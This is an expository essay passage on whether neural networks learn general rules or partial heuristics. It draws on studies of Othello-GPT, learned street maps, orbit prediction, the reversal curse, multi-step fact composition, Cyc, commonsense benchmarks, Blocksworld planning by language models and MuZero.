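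*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a kind of lottery in which random differences between the starting weights decide which frequencies grow in a network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that the different mechanisms are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Hu and colleagues make the general point that an explanation may hold for the algorithm even when the components that carry it out differ between networks. Two networks can therefore capture the same regularity even if no part of one resembles a part of the other.

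### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the squares played, such as "C5".

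After training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without the games that open at C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

A probe can decode the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and the network uses this information to predict moves. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. The network's top predictions then nearly always matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach.

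*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether the network exploits superficial statistics or keeps track of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says the network has a hidden model of both the board and the rules. The evidence that it models the board is strong, but the evidence that it models the rules is weaker.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe each hidden unit with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the game. For 913 of the 2,048 units in one of the later layers, a tree at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation in the unit's activity. An earlier study had found a unit that roughly followed the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's."

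Singh and colleagues then switched off the units that respond to a particular line of discs next to a square. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with only 0.8% of positions where a different line did. The units therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but the modest effect suggests other mechanisms contribute.

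The rulebook has one rule for all squares and directions, while Othello-GPT has different units for different lines. So although the network has a single record of the board, it updates and uses that record at least partly through many local rules. Its design may leave little alternative, because a feed-forward layer has no loop that could apply one rule to each square in turn and therefore needs a separate copy of the rule for each square.

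### Taxi routes

Checking whether a network's moves are legal is a weak test of whether it keeps track of a situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. The paper proposes two stricter tests. The network should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same situation, and when two sequences lead to different situations, it should distinguish the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

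Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of endpoints, and a probe could recover the current intersection 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the network allowed the same continuations in only about 10% of cases. A network trained on random walks did so in 50% of cases.

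These scores are strict, because one mismatch anywhere in 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. If each continuation had 50 turns, a network with one mismatch per thousand turns would fail more than three-quarters of the time. Two other findings are stronger evidence that the networks lacked a coherent map. The researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, and it contained impossible streets that would have to pass over others. A map reconstructed from true routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much more accurate. When the researchers replaced 10% of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%.

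The training data made a large difference. The network trained on random walks still completed 74% of its routes when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns at random. In Othello, the network trained on random games passed the same-situation test 98% of the time, while one trained on championship games almost never did. Expert players and efficient drivers probably reach too few of the possible situations for a network to learn how those situations connect.

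### Orbits and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between two masses at distance *r*:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

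They then trained the network further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets, and it predicted the forces poorly. A network that already worked with masses, relative positions and velocities should have learned the force easily, because these quantities determine both the orbit and the force. The researchers also used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't involve distance. When the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true quantities, the program found Newton's law every time.

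Such a search returns some formula for any set of bad predictions, so the five formulas don't mean that the network contained five laws. The experiment does show that near-perfect prediction of positions didn't make the force easy to learn. The training task didn't require the force either. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and Kepler's description was enough to predict the positions.

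Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the data was formatted. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols and learned only roughly which symbols were neighbours, so it couldn't reliably work out the distances between them. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

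They also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and explained about 90% of the variation in the force. With only two, the pattern reversed, and the probes explained 99.9% of the variation in the force. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's law gives approximately

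**r**(next) = 2**r**(now) − **r**(before) − (Δ*t*)² *GM* **r**(now)/|**r**(now)|³

Here **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun and *M* is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun.

The result shows that transformers can represent the force under suitable conditions, but it is weaker evidence that they can discover Newton's law. People who already knew the law chose the two-position input, and every simulated sun had the same mass. The formula also makes the force nearly proportional to a weighted sum of three successive positions. A probe could therefore find the force in any network that accurately predicts the next position and retains the two input positions, whether or not the network computes the force as a separate step.

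### When partial rules are enough

The network given 100 past positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the one given two, even though the two-position network's representation was closer to the underlying law. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from the last two.

Language models may do ordinary arithmetic with partial rules too. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), cited in the 2025 orbit study, found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Suppose that, for 86 + 58, some units favour answers from 140 to 149 and others favour answers that end in 4. Neither group adds the numbers, but together they single out 144. Each rule covers many sums, so a collection of rules can be far shorter than a table of answers and still get many new sums right. The collection partly meets the first two conditions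 for capturing addition but fails the third, and it will make mistakes wherever a rule is missing.

How much this difference matters depends on what the network later has to do. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned Othello moves and trained them to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The original training loss depended only on the next move, so it did little to make the networks distinguish between boards with the same legal moves.

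Even so, what the networks had learned helped with other tasks. When a transformer had to judge which colour had more discs, earlier training on moves raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%. Networks whose predictions on new tasks depended more consistently on the board also tended to do better at such judgements.

### Tests for a common structure

A test on randomly chosen new cases can't rule out that a network has learned only a collection of partial rules, because most of the new cases resemble old ones. A more demanding test is to leave a whole region out of training, as Li and colleagues did with the games that open at C5. Testing outside the training range can also distinguish networks that agree everywhere within it, like the two small networks for |*x*| that gave different answers at −3. Detours and new questions about the same situation are harder still for a system that has only learned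 to give the usual answers.

Switching off part of a network and seeing errors doesn't show that the answers have a common cause, because many accounts of what the part does would predict errors. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and deriving predictions that rival accounts don't share. They also warn that a mechanism in a model is only a hypothesis about the world. A network that fits ellipses to planetary orbits does represent ellipses, but that doesn't mean ellipses cause the planets' motion.

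If the rotation account of the addition network is right, turning the combined angle at each of its five frequencies *k* by an extra 5*k*/113 of a full turn should raise all 12,769 answers by 5, modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 22 instead of 17. To get the same result from a lookup table, someone would have to rewrite every entry.

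## Commonsense and the recombination of stored knowledge

No formula covers everyday questions the way a short one covers every sum modulo 113. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the US defence research agency DARPA, gives the example of whether an elephant can fit through a doorway. Most people have never considered this question, yet they answer it at once from what they know about elephants and doorways. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively to pursue practical goals.

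This suggests an argument that neural networks should be bad at common sense. Everyday life keeps producing combinations that nobody has met before, so a system has to combine pieces of knowledge it learned separately. To do that, it must be able to pick out each piece and use it outside the setting where it was learned. Networks don't store knowledge in such pieces, so they should do well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) lists the main findings behind the claim about storage: knowledge in weights may work in only one direction, can be hard to extract unless training presented it in varied forms, and is hard to update without side effects.

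### John loves Mary

The claim that combination requires separable pieces comes mainly from a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that human abilities are systematic. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". This systematicity is easy to explain if the mind stores sentences as strings of symbols, because the same symbols and procedure serve for both sentences about John and Mary. But engineers can train a network to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", and Fodor and Brian McLaughlin concluded in 1990 that a network is systematic only by accident.

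Paul Smolensky's reply was a method for building structured representations out of distributed patterns. Each word gets a list of numbers, and so does each role in the sentence. To bind John to the role of lover, one multiplies every number in John's list by every number in the role's list, which gives a grid. The sentence is the sum of its grids:

*S* = **John** ⊗ **lover** + **Mary** ⊗ **loved**

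Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the loved role is (0.8, −0.6). The sum for "John loves Mary" is then a grid with the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1). Taking the dot product of each row with the lover role shows who does the loving. The results are 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which together are John's pattern. The same calculation with the loved role gives (3, 1), which is Mary's. "Mary loves John" produces a different grid, with the rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4).

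Both people contribute to all four numbers, so no part of the grid represents John alone. By contrast, nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks can even process such patterns correctly without first extracting the parts. To combine pieces, a system therefore has to be able to retrieve them, but it doesn't have to store them in separate locations.

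Smolensky's construction shows that a network can be systematic, but it doesn't show that training will make it so. Classical programs aren't guaranteed to be systematic either, since a programmer can write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John." David Chalmers added that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would rule out systematicity in every neural network, including the brain. Whether trained networks are systematic is therefore a question for experiments. Robert Hadley proposed testing whether a network can handle "Mary loves John" if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training. Researchers have since run similar tests on the facts that language models learn.

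### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on statements about invented celebrities, with 30 wordings of each. Some statements put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne," and others put the name first. When asked to name the person from a description, the model was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training. If the name had come first, it was never right, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Including other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements are reversible, made no difference.

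GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. However, models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt.

The training loss explains much of this. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" makes the title more probable after the name, but the loss on that sentence doesn't depend on how probable the name is after the title. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the problem to word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations, because training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse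 the Reversal Curse*, had already improved reversal by training models on each text forwards and backwards, with names left intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used specially constructed training data to raise the reversal accuracy of a model with a billion weights from near zero to 50%.

These remedies may not produce a single fact that the model can use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to reverse facts under two training methods in which the model fills in hidden words. Probes suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries.

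A printed phone book has a milder form of the same limitation. Someone who has only a number must read it entry by entry to find the name, but a program can sort the whole book by number. Doing this for a network would require running it on every name and recording the answers. People also find it hard to recall who was born on a given date, so common sense can't require that every fact be equally easy to retrieve in both directions.

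### Reciting a fact without being able to use it

A model can recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small transformers on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave a date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then trained the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly. A larger model and more training on the single biographies did not help.

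Linear probes showed what had gone wrong in the models trained on single biographies. A probe could not recover the employer until the last word before the employer's name. Such a model had in effect learned that someone born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works at Meta, without linking Meta to the person. After training on varied biographies, a probe could recover almost all six facts as soon as the model had read the person's name. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also worked. Even with single biographies, the model then answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy. Storing facts in weights therefore doesn't by itself make them hard to extract. Varied wording should make widely discussed facts easy to use, but Gunning notes that people seldom state the most obvious facts.

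A model may be unable to reason from a fact even when it can state it. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that could give everyone's month of birth, then asked them whether the month was even-numbered. After 25,000 training examples, the models still failed unless they first wrote down the month. Judging whether a number is even was not the obstacle, since GPT-4 could do this for the sum of two small numbers in its prompt without writing out the sum.

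### Two-step questions

Answering "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires two facts, and the item that links them, Steven Spielberg, appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers call such an item a bridge. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models combine facts with written reasoning switched off, using only questions for which the model could answer each step separately. Three open language models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, correctly answered 37–64% of the two-fact questions and at most 12% of those requiring four or more facts.

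The models did much better when the prompt stated the facts, even though it used invented names and included 16 decoy chains. All three answered every two-fact question correctly, but with six facts Kimi fell to 29% and the other two did no better than chance. A model answering without written steps can therefore combine only a few facts, whether they come from the prompt or its weights, but facts in the weights are much harder to combine.

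Tests on real facts may overstate how well models combine facts, because the combination could have appeared in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. More recent models do better on questions that few people are likely to have written down, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that, without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

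One cause of failure is that a fact may take effect too late in the network. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) uses the example of teaching a model that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. To name her country's head of state, the model must represent Japan by the middle layers, where it starts to look up the answer. Ordinary further training mainly changes computation near the output, so the model answers "Japan" when asked for her country, but its middle layers still represent her old one.

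Shi tested this by replacing the activations at the bridge with those the original model produces when it reads the new country's name. With no other change, accuracy in one model rose from 21–28% to about 54%. The ability to take the second step had been intact all along. Shi then added a term to the training loss,

*L*(read) = ‖**h** − **e**‖² / ‖**e**‖²,

where **h** is the list of activations at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and **e** is the list that the original model produces for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. A further term kept other people's countries unchanged. The model then answered 71% of two-step questions that depended on a new fact. The figure after ordinary training was 30%, and before any new training the model had answered 54% of the corresponding questions about its original facts.

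This is good evidence that weights can hold facts in a form that other steps can use. It also explains some failures of fact editing, where an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome but did not update the facts that followed from the move. The method is limited because Shi had to find the right layer first, and the new fact had to lead to something the model already had stored facts about, such as Japan.

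Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, ran a test closer to Hadley's. A standard transformer answered almost none of their two-step questions when the bridge had not appeared in any two-step question during training. They then built networks that run through their layers twice and pass the bridge to the second run as a word. Two of the three versions answered almost all the questions, but only when trained on the answers alone. When training covered every token, as it does for language models, accuracy rose and then declined.

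### Writing the intermediate answer down

Written reasoning does something similar with ordinary text. Once a model has written "The director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg", the name is part of its input and enters at the first layer, so every layer that holds information about Spielberg can use it. The model has turned a fact in its weights into a separate item that it can read directly, which makes the fact explicit for the model itself. The first lookup can now finish late without blocking the second, because each new token gets its own pass through all the layers.

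This is why writing down the month fixed the answers to the question about even-numbered months. The models that failed to combine two invented facts also did well once they could write out the steps. Today's leading models usually write out their reasoning before answering a hard question, so these failures now appear mainly when a model has to answer immediately.

Reversal is harder to repair, because the missing name is the first thing the model would have to write. Allen-Zhu and Li found accuracy near zero on such questions whatever the prompt. A model could still list well-known actors, recall each one's mother and look for a match, but only if there are few enough candidates. A model that has memorised a single biography of each person could in principle recite the biography when given the name, then read off the employer. In both cases the model needs a starting point from which it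 can reach its stored knowledge.

### Cyc

The explicit approach has not produced common sense, which suggests that separable pieces of knowledge are not enough for it. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down in formal logic the common knowledge that people don't bother to state, such as that people who die stay dead, and that you can't pick something up unless you are near it. A program could address and combine the knowledge in Cyc more easily than in almost any other collection. According to Brachman and Levesque, Cyc had millions of pieces of knowledge and, by 2019, more than 1,100 reasoning modules.

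Building Cyc by hand was slow and expensive. Gunning described it in 2018 as an impressive 35-year effort that had not become a generally useful source of common sense, and Gao and colleagues say that such hand-built collections required large investments and remained incomplete. Gunning mainly blamed the use of symbols. A formal concept has precise boundaries and never quite matches the human concept behind it, and questions in ordinary English never quite match the formal concepts. Developers had to adapt Cyc's general categories to each application, and the whole system became hard for them to understand. Each statement was explicit to a logician, but millions of them were still hard to use. Programs can collect facts from the web much faster, but Gunning found the results ambiguous and inconsistent.

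Exceptions caused trouble for the logic itself. In classical logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies, and learning that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly only produces a contradiction. Researchers therefore developed logics with default rules, which apply unless something else the system knows rules them out. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) favour explicit representations, but in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* they concede that, arguably, nobody yet fully knows how to handle even "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly". They also warn that drawing conclusions from such statements often takes an impractical amount of computation.

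Brachman and Levesque think that adding more facts would not have solved the problem. Someone who tells a friend to use a little common sense wants the friend to notice which background knowledge matters and let it affect what to do next, not to compare the weights of a wheelbarrow and a grizzly bear. In their view, systems like Cyc were elaborate calculators for facts, in which the user chose the question and decided what to do with the answer. Gunning suggests that people may often picture the elephant at the doorway and see what happens, rather than combine stored statements. Common sense would then depend partly on simulation, which a store of separable facts would leave out.

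### Everyday questions in 2026

Language models now do well on many of the questions that Cyc's builders had in mind. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions that test reasoning about space, time and social situations, and the ability to spot trick wording. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and the model Claude Fable reached 81.9%. The benchmark's site has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model it has tested.

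Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured consistency as well as average accuracy in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote questions that are easy for people, then kept those that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The final benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a model had to be right on all four variants in all four attempts.

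If a model made errors at random on 3% of its answers, it would get all 16 answers in a group right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that the errors cluster in particular groups. The five best models also got every question right at least once in four attempts, so they could answer them all, but not reliably.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, which makes sense if the model misreads the picture before it starts to reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in visual counting, where models averaged only 16% even with three attempts at each question.

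Counting mugs requires no unusual combination of stored facts, so these errors give little support to the argument about weights. The benchmark can't refute the argument either, because only 16 of its 544 questions are about commonsense and physical reasoning. The scores also don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that models had failed.

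### A narrower claim

A network can recombine what is in its weights, so the argument is wrong if it denies this. It is more defensible as a claim that ordinary training makes a fact available only for the uses that lowered the loss. Those uses may not include recalling the fact in the reverse direction or using it in a further step of reasoning. Written reasoning can make up for this when the question leads the model to the first fact it needs.

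People often need common sense before anyone asks them a question. Brachman and Levesque suggest that people mainly call on it when something unexpected interrupts a routine, and then they have to recall the relevant fact from the situation alone. Suppose a language model is checking the visitor list for a film set and reaches the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer. If it can recall who Tom Cruise's mother is but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it may approve the visit without mentioning that she is the star's mother. Written reasoning would help only if something else prompted the model to think of Cruise. A benchmark that asks directly about the connection would not test whether the model notices it unprompted.

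## Planning with and without an explicit world model

By a similar argument, neural networks should be bad at planning. To choose a sequence of actions, a system has to predict the effects of each one. A network's knowledge of these effects is implicit, so it can't work through the consequences and will fail unless the problem resembles its training examples.

*Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura et al., 2021) defines a planning problem by its possible states and actions, an initial state and a goal state. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Finding one usually takes four components: a description of the current state, a world model that predicts how each action changes it, a test for the goal, and a search through possible sequences. Each component could be explicit or implicit, and the user that has to read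 it could be a person, a search program or a network.

### Three blocks on a table

Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This is a small problem in Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs. The rules, as *PlanBench* (2022) states them for language models, allow four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The hand holds one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on top. Planning programs read such rules in a formal language, where each action has conditions and effects:

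- **Unstack *x* from *y*** requires that *x* is on *y*, that *x* is clear and that the hand is empty.
- Afterwards the hand holds *x* and *y* is clear, while *x* is no longer on *y* and the hand is no longer empty.

At the start, only B and C are clear, so the program can move either B or C. Putting B on C achieves half the goal at once but leaves A under two blocks. The program works out the state after each possible move, compares it with the goal and continues from there. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

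If we replace "unstack" with "vorp", "on" with "zim", "clear" with "dax" and "the hand is empty" with "quil", then vorping C from A requires "C zim A", "C dax" and "quil" to be true. A planning program only matches symbols, so it makes the same comparisons and finds the same six actions. Most people would find the new version much harder, although the rules are as explicit for the program as before.

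### From five blocks to several hundred

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the early language models GPT-3 and BLOOM did badly on these problems, even with ordinary names and at most five blocks. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues tested newer models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% with ordinary names, but none reached 5% with disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in writing, solved 97.8% with ordinary names, 52.8% with disguised ones and 37.3% with random strings. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and ordinary names, it solved 23.6%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems under every naming scheme, in about an eighth of a second each.

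The models of that period evidently relied on familiar words. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, isolated this effect in one of them, Qwen 2.5-72B, by changing the names in the same 40 problems in stages. Its success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%. It never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions whose conditions weren't met.

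Newer models do far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, and gave each model one attempt at each task without tools. The table shows how many each system solved. Scorpion Maidu is a planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, and LAMA is an older one that researchers often use for comparison.

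| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, which had between 5 and 477 blocks, with ordinary names and 31 with random ones. The planning program Scorpion Maidu solved 29. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator task. Results varied by domain, and Gemini solved only 16 of the planetary rover tasks, compared with 34 for LAMA. The planning programs needed only one processor core and at most half an hour, whereas the models run on large clusters of specialised chips. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 of a set of hard Blocksworld problems, and the better of two planning programs solved 22 within a five-minute limit.

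Renaming doesn't fully rule out memory, because a model may recognise a familiar puzzle by its structure. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains this way. But it never recognised the other four, where it still solved 134 tasks with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary names.

These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, but they don't settle whether an implicit world model is good enough for planning. The prompt stated the conditions and effects of every action, so the models, like the planning programs, had an explicit world model to read, and they wrote out much of the rest of it themselves. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that when Gemini 3 Pro solved a Blocksworld problem, its reasoning took about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest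 plan. Summaries of that reasoning show the model tracing which blocks lie on top of the one it needs and listing them in order. This turns a shuffled list of facts into a state description that the model can read back.

Search may matter less in Blocksworld than it seems. Corrêa and colleagues note that Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method works for any arrangement and requires no search, though it can waste moves. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini's plans as almost perfectly efficient, but in a series of problems with up to 220 goal blocks, about 58% of its answers were valid plans and only 21% were the shortest possible.

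### MuZero

MuZero is a harder case for the argument, because it searches without any written rules. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by searching ahead with a perfect simulator of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with learned functions:

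*s*⁰ = *h*(observations)

*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

The first function, *h*, turns recent board positions or screen images into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The second, *g*, takes a hidden state and a possible action *a* and predicts the immediate reward *r* and the next hidden state. The third, *f*, uses a hidden state to estimate how promising each move is (*p*) and how well the game will go (*v*). Training adjusts all three functions together so that their predicted rewards, moves and values match those from actual play and from the search. The loss does not require a hidden state to record where the stones are.

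The search itself is an ordinary program. It builds a tree of possible futures and records, for each action, how often it has tried that action (*n*), the average value that followed (*Q*) and the probability from *f* (*P*). At each state it follows the action with the highest score,

*Q* + *c* *P* √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *N* is the total number of tries at that state and *c* is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried one move eight times, with *Q* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.6, and another move once, with *Q* = 0.4 and *P* = 0.3. The scores are 0.75 and 0.96, so it explores the second move next, even though the first looks better so far.

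With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator when both had up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

Planning does require predictions, and training does leave them implicit, but the argument is wrong to infer that a search can't use them. MuZero's search program has to distinguish the actions, pass each hidden state back to *g* and compare the resulting values. It needs the actions, hidden states and values in a fixed format, but it doesn't need an interpretation of the numbers in a hidden state.

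How much the search adds to what *f* has learned depends on the game. On Atari video games, MuZero played well when it followed *f* almost directly. Longer searches made it considerably stronger at Go, which *f* alone wouldn't explain. But *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that looking only two steps ahead was surprisingly effective, even in Go.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The less a way of playing resembled MuZero's own, the worse the learned model predicted its results. The score formula partly hides this weakness, because *P* steers the search towards moves MuZero would usually make, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues did not test board games, so their results don't contradict the ones for Go. Still, superhuman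 play isn't evidence that *g* has captured the rules of a game as a single law.

Hidden states can be partly readable. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. On a small Go board, the decoder showed the stones accurately in familiar positions but blurred them after 20 predicted moves. In Breakout, its pictures left out the ball even when no moves were predicted. These versions played about as well as MuZero trained without a decoder. Because their training favored states that the decoder could read, the original MuZero's states may be harder to decode.

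### Two uses of "explicit"

Researchers disagree about what to call a model like MuZero's. Schrittwieser and colleagues call it implicit, and so does *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), which treats "implicit" and "value-equivalent" as synonyms. A value-equivalent model must predict rewards and values accurately but need not represent anything else about the world.

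*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit world models differently. An explicit world model learns how states change in a form that a system can run forward to predict the results of its actions. An implicit one holds predictive patterns inside a larger network, with no separate function for how the world changes. MuZero's model is explicit by this definition, because the search can call the dynamics function *g* separately.

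Neither use depends on whether a person can read the model. A person with a copy of MuZero can run *g* but can't look up a rule of Go in it. If explicit knowledge has to come in separate units that its user can read directly, then MuZero's search tree is explicit for the search program, which can look up the record for any action. The knowledge in *g* is implicit even for that program, which can use it only by running *g*. The Blocksworld rules are explicit in all these senses, as a world model written in clear code would be.

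### What readable rules still allow

With written rules, a program can check a plan before anyone acts on it. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator, which applies the actions one at a time, checks that each action's conditions hold, and confirms that the final state meets the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues combined o1 with such a checker, which guaranteed that any plan the combined system accepted was correct under the stated rules. MuZero evaluates its plans with the same learned model that produced them, so an error in *g* can go unnoticed. It receives the list of legal moves only for the current position, not for the later positions it simulates.

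Written rules are also easy to change one at a time. Suppose C turns out to be too heavy to lift. An engineer adds this condition to the rules for picking up and unstacking, and a planning program can then reach only three states: B on the table, B in the hand and B on C. None of them has A on B, so the program proves that no plan exists. A language model can read the new condition in its prompt, but it may not draw the right conclusion. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems in 2024, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54. MuZero has no written rules to edit and would normally need more training. *On the role of planning* found that searching with MuZero's model could make up for small changes in the environment but didn't produce strong generalisation to new environments.

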